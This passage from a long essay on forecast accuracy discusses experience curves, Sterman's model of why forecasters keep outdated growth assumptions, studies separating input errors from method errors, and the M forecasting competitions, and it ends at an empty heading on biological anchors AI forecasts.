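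The foundation concludes that very few studies allow confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate, and it finds the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as a baseline unconvincing. It commissioned the same research team to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but advises against drawing major conclusions from that either, partly because the team treated every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen. A forecast that a country's population will reach a certain size in 2000 is not really a prediction about timing.

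### The cost of energy technologies

Forecasts of technology costs make it easier to compare methods, because experts and models can forecast the same number. The usual model is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. If cost is $C_0$ when total production is $X_0$, then at total production $X$ it is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b}$$

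The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is $1-2^{-b}$. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs 100 dollars today will cost 33 dollars after five doublings.

This forecast has two core assumptions, the learning rate and the number of doublings. A forecaster who assumes a learning rate of 15% will expect a cost of 44 dollars, which is 35% too high. If she has the right learning rate but assumes only three doublings, she will expect 51 dollars, or 56% too high. So a forecaster who used the IEA's low projections of solar growth would have overestimated the cost of solar panels even with a perfect experience curve. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries, and warns that outdated inputs can steer investment toward less effective technologies.

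*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which projections from experience curves outperformed experts' forecasts of energy technology costs. This is further evidence that method matters, and it is harder to dismiss than the results for technology in general because both methods were used to forecast costs.

The learning curve may have been more accurate than the experts because of its assumptions, its structure, or both. An analyst estimates the learning rate from actual costs, so the curve starts from recent data. It also makes cost depend on production, which an expert may overlook. Re-estimating the curve from data that end five years earlier could separate these explanations. If it is still more accurate than the experts, newer data can't be the main reason.

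The structure of an experience curve can change a cost forecast even when the learning rate is the same. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The analyst has to decide, for example, whether makers of one type learn from the production of another. Suppose cumulative production of each of two types is 1 gigawatt, and the first then rises to 7 gigawatts while the second stays at 1. If the types share all their learning, their combined production has gone from 2 to 8 gigawatts, and with a learning rate of 20% the cost of both falls by 36%. If they share none, the cost of the second type doesn't fall.

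Whether learning is shared is a belief built into the model, so by the definition used here this is a difference in method. It shows that method can change a forecast a great deal, but the projections would have to be compared with later costs to tell whether a more detailed structure is more accurate.

A new technology has too little production history for forecasters to estimate its learning rate. Sievert and colleagues (2024), whose work the geothermal study describes, therefore asked experts to judge how complex a technology's design is and how much its makers have to customize it. The researchers then used learning rates observed in technologies with similar characteristics. This resembles reference class forecasting, except that the past cases supply a core assumption and the model still produces the forecast. Experts can also judge these characteristics more reliably than they can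 predict costs. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones, so that figure alone doesn't show how useful the projections would have been to an investor.

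## Why forecasters keep outdated assumptions

Audits can show that forecasters kept an old growth rate or birth rate after the data contradicted it, but they rarely show why. John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, tried to explain the delay with a small model of how people form beliefs about growth. He applied it to American energy forecasts in *Modeling the formation of expectations* (1986), and to energy and inflation forecasts in a companion paper, *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models* (1986).

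As late as 1974, some energy forecasters expected the United States to use nearly 130 quadrillion BTU, or quads, in 1985 (a quad is about 1.06 exajoules). Actual use was less than 74 quads, so their forecasts were about 75% too high. They had overestimated annual growth over those 11 years by roughly 5 percentage points, twice the error in the official forecast of 1972.

### Three delays in recognizing a new trend

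In Sterman's model, forecasters extend recent growth into the future, but a change in growth reaches their forecasts only after three delays.

Forecasters keep outdated assumptions partly because they need time to measure current conditions. Agencies take from a few weeks to a year to collect and publish economic data, and often longer for data on population or the environment. Forecasters then have to average out the noise. They judge growth by comparing current conditions with a past reference level, and the further back they look, the longer they take to notice a change. Even after noticing a new trend, some won't act on it until it has become conventional wisdom. Managers who built their careers in the high-growth 1950s and 1960s may treat several slow years as an aberration. If they do, beliefs may change only as fast as organizations replace their managers.

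Let $C$ be actual energy use, $P$ the level forecasters perceive, and $R$ their reference level. The measuring delay is $m$ years, the reference period is $h$ years, and the delay in accepting a new trend is $a$ years. Perceived use moves toward actual use, and the reference level moves toward perceived use:

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{C-P}{m}\qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{P-R}{h}$$

The gap between them gives the growth rate that the data indicate, $I$, and believed growth, $B$, moves toward that:

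$$I=\frac{P-R}{hR}\qquad\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=\frac{I-B}{a}$$

A forecast made in year $t$ for year $Y$ assumes that believed growth will continue:

$$F=P\,(1+mB)\,e^{B(Y-t)}$$

The term $1+mB$ adds the growth that forecasters think has happened since the last measurement. If energy use grows at a steady rate for long enough, $B$ settles at that rate and the forecast is right, however long the delays are. The delays cause errors only when the growth rate changes.

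### How well the model fits

Sterman looked for the delays that brought the model's forecasts closest to those forecasters actually made. Forecasters disagreed, and the model produces only one forecast a year, so its average error can't be zero. The error would be lowest if the model matched the median forecast every year.

| Target year | Measuring delay (years) | Reference period (years) | Acceptance delay (years) | Average error (quads) | Lowest possible error (quads) |
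|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 1985 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 2000, exponential growth | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 16.7 |
| 2000, linear growth | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 16.7 |

For 1980 and 1985, the estimated delays are between one and four years. The model's error exceeds the minimum by 5% of the average forecast for 1980 and by 2% for 1985. This is a good fit, although the 1980 error is still about twice the minimum.

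The individual delays are less certain than they appear in the table. A longer reference period affects believed growth in nearly the same way as slower acceptance of a new trend, so the forecasts mainly determine the total delay, which is 6.7 years for 1980 and 7.6 years for 1985.

The model at first did badly on forecasts for 2000. The best-fitting delays in measuring energy use and accepting a trend were only a month or two, implying that forecasters reacted faster to the latest news when looking further ahead. The simulated forecasts also swung with every business cycle and reached more than 250 quads in 1969. When Sterman instead used the delays he had estimated for 1985, the swings shrank, but the simulated forecasts were consistently too high.

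He then replaced exponential growth with linear growth, so energy use rises by the same amount each year and its percentage growth rate falls. Over 28 years, growth that starts at 3.5% multiplies energy use by 2.7 if exponential and by 2.0 if linear. This change removed almost all the bias and brought the error to within 3% of the average forecast of the minimum.

Forecasters may have reasoned that rapid growth could not last until 2000, or they may have underestimated exponential growth, which is a common mistake. If it was a mistake, it made their forecasts more accurate, since actual use in 2000 was only about 98 quads. The linear version is weaker evidence for the model than the fits for 1980 and 1985, because Sterman adopted it after the exponential version had failed. It also fits the 1980 and 1985 forecasts significantly worse, so no single rule explains all three sets of forecasts.

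### What a delay does to a forecast

Suppose energy use has been growing by 3.5% a year and then stops growing. If forecasters adjust their beliefs with a single delay of three years, the growth rate they believe in after $t$ years is $3.5\%\times e^{-t/3}$. The table compares this with the full model, using the three delays Sterman estimated for the 1985 forecasts. The overestimates are for a forecast 15 years ahead and include only the error in the growth rate.

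| Years since growth stopped | Believed growth, single delay | Overestimate | Believed growth, three delays | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 69% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 46% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 21% | 2.9% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 2.2% | 39% |

With three delays in a row, the forecast barely changes in the first year because new data have to pass through each delay before affecting it. Only part of the overestimate is assumption drag, since a forecaster could reasonably expect most of the old growth to return after one year without growth, but still expecting 2.2% after five years would be hard to defend.

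### Why complex models behaved like trend lines

Many of the forecasts that Sterman's model imitates came from large, costly models that do not look like simple extrapolation. His explanation is that every such model needs some outside inputs, and theory offers little guidance on at least one of them, so forecasters extrapolate that input or choose a value that makes the result look reasonable.

When a model's inputs are hard to pin down, its forecast can drift toward the conventional wisdom even if no one is trying to cheat. One modeler might assume that the economy will grow by 4% a year and that energy use per dollar of output will fall by 0.5% a year. Another might assume the same economic growth, but have energy prices rise by 1.7% a year and each 1% rise in prices cut energy use by 0.3%. Both get energy growth of about 3.5% a year. If a third modeler gets 2% when everyone else expects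 3.5%, she will probably suspect her price assumption and look for a better one. She is less likely to check her inputs if she gets 3.5% herself.

Modelers also adjust the output directly, and Sterman notes that most econometric forecasts are heavily adjusted this way. Modelers defend this as a means of using expert knowledge and the latest data, but it also reintroduces their own biases. Sterman cites a finding that inflation forecasts from DRI, a commercial forecaster with a large econometric model, were virtually identical to those of a panel of economists.

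This argument is about how modelers work, but Sterman did not observe them choosing their inputs. Keepin's reproduction of the Austrian energy study with a hand calculator is more direct evidence, but it covers only one model.

### What a good fit cannot prove

A formula based only on past energy use can reproduce the forecasts fairly well, although forecasters may not have used such a formula. Sterman acknowledges this but infers that other information only weakly affected the forecasts.

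That inference is stronger than the data allow. The delays can be estimated only from changes in growth, and by far the largest change in the period was the slowdown after 1973. Energy prices rose and the economy weakened at about the same time. A forecaster who ignored past growth and reasoned from prices and incomes would also have lowered her forecasts in the following years. To tell her apart from someone extending a trend, an auditor would need a case where the cause was visible before growth changed, like the spread of air conditioning in California. In *To TREND or not to*, Miczka (2006) similarly criticizes this way of modeling beliefs for leaving out causal reasoning.

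The average forecast can also decline smoothly when individual forecasters change their minds abruptly. This would happen if a third of them dropped the old growth rate entirely in the first year, and a third of the rest did so in each later year. This would call for a different remedy, because forecasters who adjust gradually need to give new data more weight, while holdouts need a reason to look at the data at all. Sterman concludes that only a detailed study of individual forecasters could show whether their errors came from deliberate calculation or unconscious bias.

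### Anchoring on the past

Sterman's inflation data provide some evidence of bias. Since 1946 the columnist Joseph Livingston had asked a panel of economists twice a year to forecast consumer prices. They consistently underestimated inflation as it accelerated in the 1960s and 1970s, and missed its turning points. Sterman simulated their six-month forecasts using delays he had chosen in advance: 2 months for measurement, 12 for the reference period and 2 for acceptance. The simulated forecasts were higher than the panel's and closer to actual inflation.

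The panel may have been anchoring, or starting from a familiar figure and adjusting too little. Sterman modeled this by making each forecast a weighted average of recent inflation and a slow-moving anchor based on about ten years of data. With a quarter of the weight on the anchor, a forecaster who sees recent inflation of 10% but has an anchor of 4% will predict 8.5%. Adding the anchor reduced the average gap between simulated and actual forecasts from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points. It also helped explain why the panel expected too much inflation after 1983, when inflation had fallen but the anchor was still high.

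Longer delays could also have explained the low forecasts of the 1970s, but then the simulated peaks would have come too late. But Sterman added the anchor after seeing the bias, so some improvement in fit was to be expected. He also cites independent evidence from laboratory experiments, in which people typically made only a fifth to a half of the adjustment that probability theory required. If the evidence justified cutting a growth assumption from 3.5% to 1.5%, such a person would cut it only to between 2.5% and 3.1%.

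Personal experience can also anchor expectations. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines the surge in American inflation in 2021. In February of that year, before any large surprise in the data, respondents over 60 expected inflation of 4.0%, and those under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year the gap had widened to nearly two points. Older respondents had lived through the inflation of the 1970s. They had also expected somewhat higher inflation than younger ones before 2020, so part of their success in 2021 came from a standing belief that happened to suit the year, but they also raised their expectations faster.

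### Borrowed inputs and shared beliefs

A forecaster can use an outdated assumption without having chosen it. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, notes that firms can build official population forecasts into their own models with or without changes. Statistical agencies leave users responsible for treating these projections as forecasts, which can mean no one checks whether the assumptions still hold.

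Delays add up when forecasters rely on each other's forecasts. Suppose an agency publishes a population projection in 1972 based on data up to 1970. An economist uses it in a forecast in 1973, and an energy analyst uses the economist's forecast in 1975. Each used the latest available figures, yet the energy forecast depends on population data that are five years old. In the earlier model of randomly shifting growth, using a growth rate five years out of date raised the typical error of a 10-year forecast by half.

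Borrowed assumptions can strongly affect a forecast. Glas and Heinisch (2021) studied a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters and found that inflation forecasts were closely associated with the oil prices the forecasters assumed.

Drag may also persist because environmental forecasters, as Ascher observes, share outlooks, methods and data. A forecaster who checks her growth rate against her colleagues' will find that they agree, even if they all took it from the same old source. Ascher also points out that policy-makers tend to find a forecast useful if it matches what they already believe. An analyst who gives up a shared assumption too early may therefore lose her audience, and because environmental forecasts have long horizons, it could take decades for events to prove her right. For example, the experts who gave the Lovins energy scenario the lowest grade had no outcome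 to compare it with.

During the 2021 inflation surge, the Blue Chip consensus, an average of forecasts by American economists, rose every month after January, from 2.0% to 4.6% in December. Some of the rise was a response to new data, but eleven increases in a row suggest that forecasters were also slow to give up the old trend.

Forecasts can miss in the same direction for years for reasons other than outdated assumptions. The IMF reports that forecasts of global growth made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Those forecasts were made between 1998 and 2008, mostly before the financial crisis. The forecasters may have been too optimistic, but they could not have ignored a slowdown that hadn't happened yet.

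### The cost of updating too fast

Assumption drag often begins when forecasters reasonably doubt that a change will last. Keilman explains that forecasters who mistake a real trend shift for a random fluctuation make large errors until they accept the new trend. Those who mistake a random fluctuation for a shift, as Danish road forecasters did after the oil crises, introduce errors that go up and down from one forecast to the next.

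How fast a forecaster should update depends on how noisy the data are. Suppose she revises her belief about growth once a year by moving it a fraction $k$ of the way toward the latest figure. The true trend shifts at random by a typical $s$ percentage points a year, and the latest figure differs from the trend by a typical $n$ points. Over many years, the typical error in her belief is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-k)^2s^2+k^2n^2}{1-(1-k)^2}}$$

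The term with $s$ is the cost of updating slowly, and the term with $n$ is the cost of reacting to noise. With trend shifts of 0.3 points a year, the errors in believed growth, in percentage points, are:

| Fraction of the gap closed each year | Error with little noise (0.5 points) | Error with a lot of noise (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| One half | 0.34 | 1.17 |
| One quarter | 0.39 | 0.83 |
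| One tenth | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The forecaster who closes only a tenth of the gap each year does worst when the data are calm and best when they are noisy. An auditor therefore can't identify drag from the speed of updating alone. Monthly inflation, for example, is very noisy. Sterman reports that its standard deviation in the United States was larger than its average between 1947 and 1986. Smoothing it over 12 months removes 97% of the month-to-month noise, but after a year the smoothed figure reflects only 63% of a change in trend.

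Forecasters seem to update fairly often at short horizons. A World Economic Forum article (2014) reports that revisions to consensus economic forecasts tend to go in the same direction as earlier ones, a sign of slow updating. If each forecaster updates only from time to time, this pattern implies an update about every six months in both advanced and emerging economies.

That figure describes consensus forecasts, and the best forecasters may behave differently. The average forecast can also adjust too slowly even when some individuals revise their own forecasts too far. Sterman's comparison is a better guide to what would have improved accuracy. His simple rule beat the Livingston panel by giving recent inflation more weight than the panel apparently did, but inflation was mostly rising in that period, which favored such a rule.

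Information about causes can help when faster updating can't. In December 2020, American inflation data did not yet show the coming surge, so a forecaster who reacted instantly to every new figure would still have missed it. Stevanović estimated a simple statistical model on the full historical record, and it forecast inflation of about 3.5% for 2021. When he adjusted the forecast for the errors the model had made in 1978 and 1979, it rose to 6.83%, compared with an actual average of 6.93%. He argues that forecasters could have seen the resemblance to the 1970s at the time, because supply chains were under unprecedented pressure, commodity prices were rising and interest rates were low. But he chose the comparison knowing how 2021 had turned out, and a forecaster who expected a repeat of the 1970s whenever commodity prices rose would probably have raised several false alarms.

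## Studies that separate assumptions from method

Two kinds of study can help separate errors in a forecast's inputs from errors in its model. In one, researchers keep the forecasters' model, or a statistical approximation of it, and estimate what the forecast would have been with correct inputs. In the other, they give several methods the same data and compare the errors.

### German growth forecasts with correct inputs

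For *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, researchers at the Halle Institute for Economic Research collected 1,390 forecasts of German economic growth that 12 institutions made for 1992 to 2018. All the forecasts had horizons of less than two years. Many institutions also published their assumptions about the oil price, the dollar exchange rate and the growth of world trade, but only 622 forecasts came with all three.

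The researchers used a regression to compare the squared errors in the growth forecasts with the squared errors in their three assumptions. The squared errors in the assumptions explained 75% of the variation in the squared errors of the forecasts. They also estimated that if all three assumptions had been correct, the forecasts' root mean squared error would have fallen from 1.52% to 1.13%.

That is a fall of only about a quarter. The squares of the two figures are 2.31 and 1.28, so correct assumptions would have removed 45% of the mean squared error, well short of 75%. The 75% is the share of the differences in error between forecasts that assumptions explain, while the 45% is the share of the average squared error that correcting them would remove. Suppose every forecast has a squared error of 1 unrelated to its assumptions, and wrong assumptions add between 0 and 3, with an average of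 1. Assumptions then explain all the differences between forecasts, but correcting them removes only half of the average squared error.

The two figures also come from different versions of the regression:

| Differences the regression allows for | Variation explained | Squared growth error added by a 5-point error in world trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2.1 |
| Between institutions | 76% | 2.1 |
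| Between years | 86% | 0.9 |
| Between institutions, years and horizons | 91% | 0.8 |

The 75% comes from the first version of the regression and the 45% from the last. Once the regression allows some years to be harder to forecast than others, the estimated effect of world trade falls by more than half. The 45% could be too low, because if every institution wrongly expects trade to grow in the same year, the regression attributes much of that shared mistake to the year and not to the assumption. But the first version attributes too much to the assumptions. It predicts an average squared error of about zero when all three are right, even though a forecast of German growth can go wrong for other reasons.

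These results depend heavily on 2009, when world trade fell by almost 13% and German output by more than 5% after the financial crisis. Forecasters who had not foreseen the crash were wrong about both. Leaving out the forecasts for 2009, about 6% of the total, cut the estimated effect of world trade by roughly two thirds. The crisis also hurt German banks and investment directly, so a forecaster who knew the trade figure in advance would have learned that a crash was coming, as well as how much Germany would export.

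The researchers did not rerun the institutions' models, which are not public. They also note that their results show causation only if forecasters choose their assumptions first and then forecast growth. A forecaster who already expects weak growth in Germany might lower her trade assumption to match.

Heinisch and colleagues tried to solve this problem in their 2025 reanalysis, which added forecasts for 2019. They predicted each institution's assumption errors from those of the other institutions for the same year and horizon. One institution's pessimism about Germany shouldn't affect what the others assumed, so it shouldn't affect the predicted part of that institution's error. In a simple version of this analysis, the effect of world trade errors was about a quarter larger than in the ordinary regression. Versions that used machine learning to handle hundreds of control variables mostly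 found an effect in the same direction. The results for oil prices were ambiguous, and in some versions larger oil price errors went with smaller growth errors.

Using the other institutions' errors does not remove the effect of a crisis that surprised everyone, and allowing for differences between years does not fully remove it. Two forecasts for 2009 could both be published in 2008, one in spring and one in December, but only the December forecaster could take the crash into account. The reanalysis strengthens the case that trade assumptions matter, but its larger estimate may still include some of the crisis's effect.

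In the German data, allowing for differences between institutions raised the variation explained by less than half a percentage point. The institutions included the central bank, several research institutes and the International Monetary Fund, so they probably used a range of models. This small effect fits Ascher's conclusion that method is secondary, but the forecasts may also have been similar because the institutions read each other's.

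*How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* cites similar results for the European Commission. In one study, wrong assumptions accounted for more than half of the variance in the Commission's year-ahead errors but had little effect on its current-year forecasts. In an earlier study, assumptions and the international environment together accounted for up to about 60% of the year-ahead error. Assumptions can be expected to matter more at the longer horizon because a wrong one has more time to affect the economy.

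None of this is evidence of assumption drag. Forecasters often set these inputs by rule, such as holding the exchange rate or the inflation-adjusted oil price at its current level. Such an assumption is up to date when the forecaster makes it and goes wrong because of what happens later.

### Climate projections with corrected emissions

Climate projections allow a cleaner test because the physics and the assumptions are easier to separate. A climate modeler assumes how much carbon dioxide and other gases people will emit, which depends on economics and politics. The model then calculates how much the planet will warm. If the projection is wrong, an auditor can check whether the model would have been right with the actual emissions.

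Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers, measured in watts per square meter. Suppose a modeler assumes that forcing will rise by 1.5 watts and projects 0.9 °C of warming, but forcing rises by 1 watt and the planet warms by 0.6 °C. The projection is 50% too high, but the warming per watt is 0.6 °C in both cases, so the whole error comes from the assumed forcing.

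*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) assesses 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual forcing. This correction treats warming as proportional to forcing, which is only approximately true, and estimates of past forcing are uncertain.

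Wrong assumptions therefore explain four of the seven failures. But the projections show how much a good method can contribute. Global temperature had changed little between the 1940s and 1970, so someone extending that trend would have expected little warming. The modelers forecast the shift to warming before it was clear in the temperature record because they knew its cause. Energy forecasters in the 1970s had no relationship as reliable as the one between greenhouse gases and temperature.

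### Econometric models compared with simpler methods

Armstrong published *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* in 1978, the same year as Ascher's book. He surveyed 21 experts in econometrics. Of these, 95% thought that econometric models made more accurate short-term forecasts than other methods, and 72% thought that more complex methods were more accurate than simpler ones. He then looked for published tests of both beliefs.

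Econometric models did better than extrapolation or expert judgment in six of 16 comparisons of genuine short-term forecasts, about equally well in three and worse in seven. None of the six wins was statistically significant. Most of the studies did not report enough data to test for significance, and some had small samples, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Armstrong also reports a test that combines the two designs. In eight studies, researchers gave econometric models information from the period being forecast, such as the actual values of their inputs, and compared the models' forecasts with extrapolations made without it. The extrapolations were more accurate in six of the eight. If wrong inputs had been the models' main problem, correct inputs should have made the models more accurate than the extrapolations. None of the studies reported a significant difference, but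 the results suggest that the equations were at least part of the problem in short-term economic forecasts. That supports Ascher's doubts about sophisticated methods, but not his view that assumptions explain most of the error.

The result was different at long horizons, where Armstrong found only three studies that compared methods, on subjects such as the demand for cars and energy. Econometric models were more accurate in all three. In two studies that compared several horizons, their advantage grew with the horizon. This may be because incomes and prices hardly change in a year but change a great deal in ten, which makes a model that links them to demand more useful over longer periods. These results count against Ascher, who was mainly concerned with long-range forecasts. But three studies are very few, and Armstrong had worked on two of them.

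His evidence on complexity is less relevant to planners than it may appear. Simpler methods did better in seven of 11 comparisons, but only one of the 11 was about the economy. Most of the others involved predicting things like students' grades, job success or the length of a hospital stay. Researchers typically compared a regression, which estimates how much weight each factor should have, with a formula that weighted all factors equally.

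*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) drew on far more evidence. Green and Armstrong searched specifically for studies in which complex methods had been more accurate, and asked other researchers to send counterexamples. But most of the suggested studies defined complexity by the number of variables in a model, so they did not count under Green and Armstrong's definition, which depends on whether users can understand the method. Green and Armstrong made that judgment themselves. Under their definition, a large energy model with dozens of inputs could count as simple if its users understood how it worked.

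If complexity raises error by 27%, as they found on average, switching to a simpler method reduces it by about 21%. In the German study, correct assumptions would have reduced error by 26%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different problems and measures of error, but it doesn't suggest that method is unimportant. A forecaster can choose a simpler method today, whereas achieving the full 26% reduction would have required knowing three future quantities exactly. Better research into the assumptions would bring only part of that reduction.

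#### Simple and complex population models

Demographers have had the same debate. In *Further Thoughts on Simplicity and Complexity in Population Projection Models* (1997), Stanley Smith concluded that complex models had not forecast total population more accurately than simple ones. Much of the evidence came from American states and counties, where people move in and out easily, and a detailed model of births and deaths can't help much in predicting migration.

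National populations seem to be different, at least at long horizons. In the National Research Council's comparison, extending each country's latest growth rate did about as well as the official forecasts at five years, but considerably worse at 25. The official forecasts' advantage could have come from the cohort-component method or from the forecasters' assumptions about how birth and death rates would change. To separate the two, an auditor could run the cohort-component method with birth and death rates held constant. If it still beat extending the growth rate, the advantage would come from knowing the population's age structure. Otherwise, it would come from the assumptions.

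### Forecasting competitions

Armstrong and Green had argued for simple methods for decades, so evidence from independent tests is valuable. The best-known tests are six competitions organized by Makridakis and colleagues. According to Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) in *The M6 forecasting competition*, participants usually received the earlier part of each series but no information that would identify it. A participant might have known that a series was monthly, for example, but not that it recorded ice cream sales.

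| Competition | Results published | Data | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1982 | 997 series in the comparison shown | A simple method had 12% less error than a Bayesian one |
| Second | 1993 | 29 series | A simple method had 28% less error than Box-Jenkins models |
| Third | 2000 | 3,003 series | A simple method had 3% less error than Box-Jenkins models |
| Fourth | 2020 | 100,000 series | A hybrid with machine learning had almost 10% less error than a simple benchmark |
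| Fifth | 2022 | Walmart sales | The best machine-learning entry had over 20% less error than the best simple benchmark |
| Sixth | 2023 | 100 financial assets | 23% of teams beat a forecast of equal probabilities |

The simple method in the first row is exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most. The Bayesian method combines earlier beliefs with the data. Box-Jenkins models forecast a series from its own past values and past errors.

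*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) gives the figures for the second and third competitions. The large margin in the second is based on only 29 series. In the third, which had 3,003 series, the margin shrank to 3%, and a plain average of three kinds of smoothing beat the Box-Jenkins models by 4%. The early rounds are therefore better evidence that complex statistical methods didn't improve accuracy than that they reduced it much.

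#### What machine learning changed

Sophisticated methods had their first clear success in the fourth competition, but only when combined with older ones. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), six of the 49 competitors used machine learning alone, and all six did worse than an average of three simple methods. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The most accurate method was the hybrid in the table, which combined exponential smoothing with machine learning. INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* concludes that both kinds of method have limited value on their own.

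The winners of that round also trained their models on many series at once. A model trained on 100,000 series can learn from all of them how quickly growth tends to fade, instead of relying on one short series.

In the fifth competition, the leading entries used machine learning without combining it with statistical methods. The data suited machine learning because it covered thousands of related products sold in the same stores and included information such as prices and the calendar. Simple methods no longer generally won by then, although most teams still failed to beat the best simple benchmark.

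The sixth competition was much harder. Twelve times over a year, teams estimated how 50 American stocks and 50 investment funds would rank against each other over the next four weeks. The benchmark gave every asset the same chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 beat it overall and only three beat it every month. A sophisticated method can add little if market prices already reflect most of what anyone could learn from the data.

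That competition also provides some evidence on updating. Teams that did not submit new forecasts kept their old ones, and by the last round only 28% of teams were still updating. All five winners of the forecasting prizes had updated every time, but across all teams, the number of updates had little relation to accuracy. The winners may have updated because they were serious teams, without the updates being the reason they won.

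#### A 2026 comparison on one company's data

Newer methods include time series foundation models, which learn from a very large collection of data and can then forecast a new series without further training. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested six of these models alongside 18 other methods. They used sales data from their employer, an American marketplace for technical repair work, and forecast six months ahead.

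The results depended on what was being forecast. The company's own simple method takes sales in the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth. For the company's total sales, it ranked second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. For sales to each of 1,887 customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 of the other 24 methods were significantly better.

The total is easier to forecast because the ups and downs of individual customers mostly cancel out. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while sales to the median customer move by 32%. The researchers also divided the customers into groups and forecast each group's total. Even with five groups, the simple method fell from fifth to 12th place on one measure of rank. They found the same reversal on the Walmart data from the fifth competition, where the simple method came first on total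 sales and last on individual series. Adding foundation models changed which method ranked first on the total.

Even for individual customers, a complex model did only slightly better than a simple method. The foundation model TimesFM 2.5 had 24% less error than the company's method, but a weighted average of the last three months, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet, had 22% less. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing a poor simple method with a better one. The company's method relies heavily on sales from a year earlier, so it may have done badly on individual customers because those figures were out of date or unusual.

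Islam and Mohammed could compare tens of thousands of errors for individual customers, but only 126 for the total. With so few, they could easily miss a real difference between methods. Most of the forecasts Ascher studied were also of totals, such as a country's population or energy use. The problem is much worse there, because forecasts of American energy use in 2000, for example, can be checked against only one outcome.

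### One long-range forecast after a trend shift

A method's average error across many series mostly reflects how it performs when nothing unusual happens, so a planner who needs to know energy use in 20 years can't simply choose the method that won the latest competition. Suppose 2% of the series in a competition go through a trend shift. One method keeps the old trend and misses by 10% on stable series and 40% on shifted ones. Another reacts quickly and misses by 12% and 20%. The first method wins, with an average error of 10.6% compared with 12.2%, although its error is twice as large after a shift. The second would win only if more than about 9% of the series had shifted.

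The horizons also differ. The first competition's forecasts extended at most 18 periods ahead, or a year and a half for monthly data. A 2-point error in annual growth compounds to only about 3% over 18 months, but to almost 50% over 20 years.

Because the competitions hide the identity of each series, participants can't bring in core assumptions from outside, good or bad. For example, a participant who doesn't know that a series is household electricity use can't check how many homes already have air conditioning. This makes the competitions a fair test of method, but they can't measure how much accuracy forecasters would gain by improving their assumptions instead.

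Some evidence suggests the gain can be large. Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to be cautious about extending a trend when known causes push the other way. In ten comparisons, following this advice reduced error by 30% on average. That is about three times the margin by which the hybrid beat the benchmark in the fourth competition, although the two figures come from different data.

#### Growth that fades

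The competitions do offer long-range forecasters one useful lesson. The simple method that beat the Box-Jenkins models in the second and third rounds was a damped trend, in which growth gradually fades. If the current level is $L$ and the current yearly increase is $T$, the forecast for $h$ years ahead is

$$F_h = L + T(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

The damping factor $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each year's increase is 10% smaller than the one before.

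The last official American energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo started from about 75 exajoules. The table shows what other assumptions about growth would have produced for 2000, when actual use was 103 exajoules:

| Assumed growth | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% a year (the official forecast) | 201 | +95% |
| Same increase every year | 150 | +46% |
| Damped, factor 0.95 | 114 | +10% |
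| Damped, factor 0.90 | 98 | −5% |

A forecaster who chose a damping factor of 0.9 could have avoided almost all of the error without knowing anything about oil prices. But energy use had grown steadily for two decades, so the data gave her little reason to expect growth to slow. She could have justified the factor only from experience with other series, much as the winners of the fourth competition trained their models on many series at once.

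It is also hard to say whether the damped trend is a better method or a better assumption. The idea that growth will fade is built into it, so by the definition used here that idea is part of the method, but it has the same effect as assuming a lower growth rate. It can also be wrong. Solar power additions kept growing for two decades, so a damped trend would have been too low for the same reason as the IEA's projections, though probably by less, since the agency assumed no growth in additions at all.

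Caution can also lead to drag. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking for evidence whenever someone claims that the past is no longer a guide, because such claims have led to disastrous forecasts. In 1975, the claim that American energy use would no longer grow with the economy was of this kind, and only about two years of data supported it. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend using the most recent data and looking for evidence about causes. In this case the causes were visible before the trend was clear, since energy prices had risen steeply and given people a reason to use less.

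## The biological anchors forecast of advanced AI

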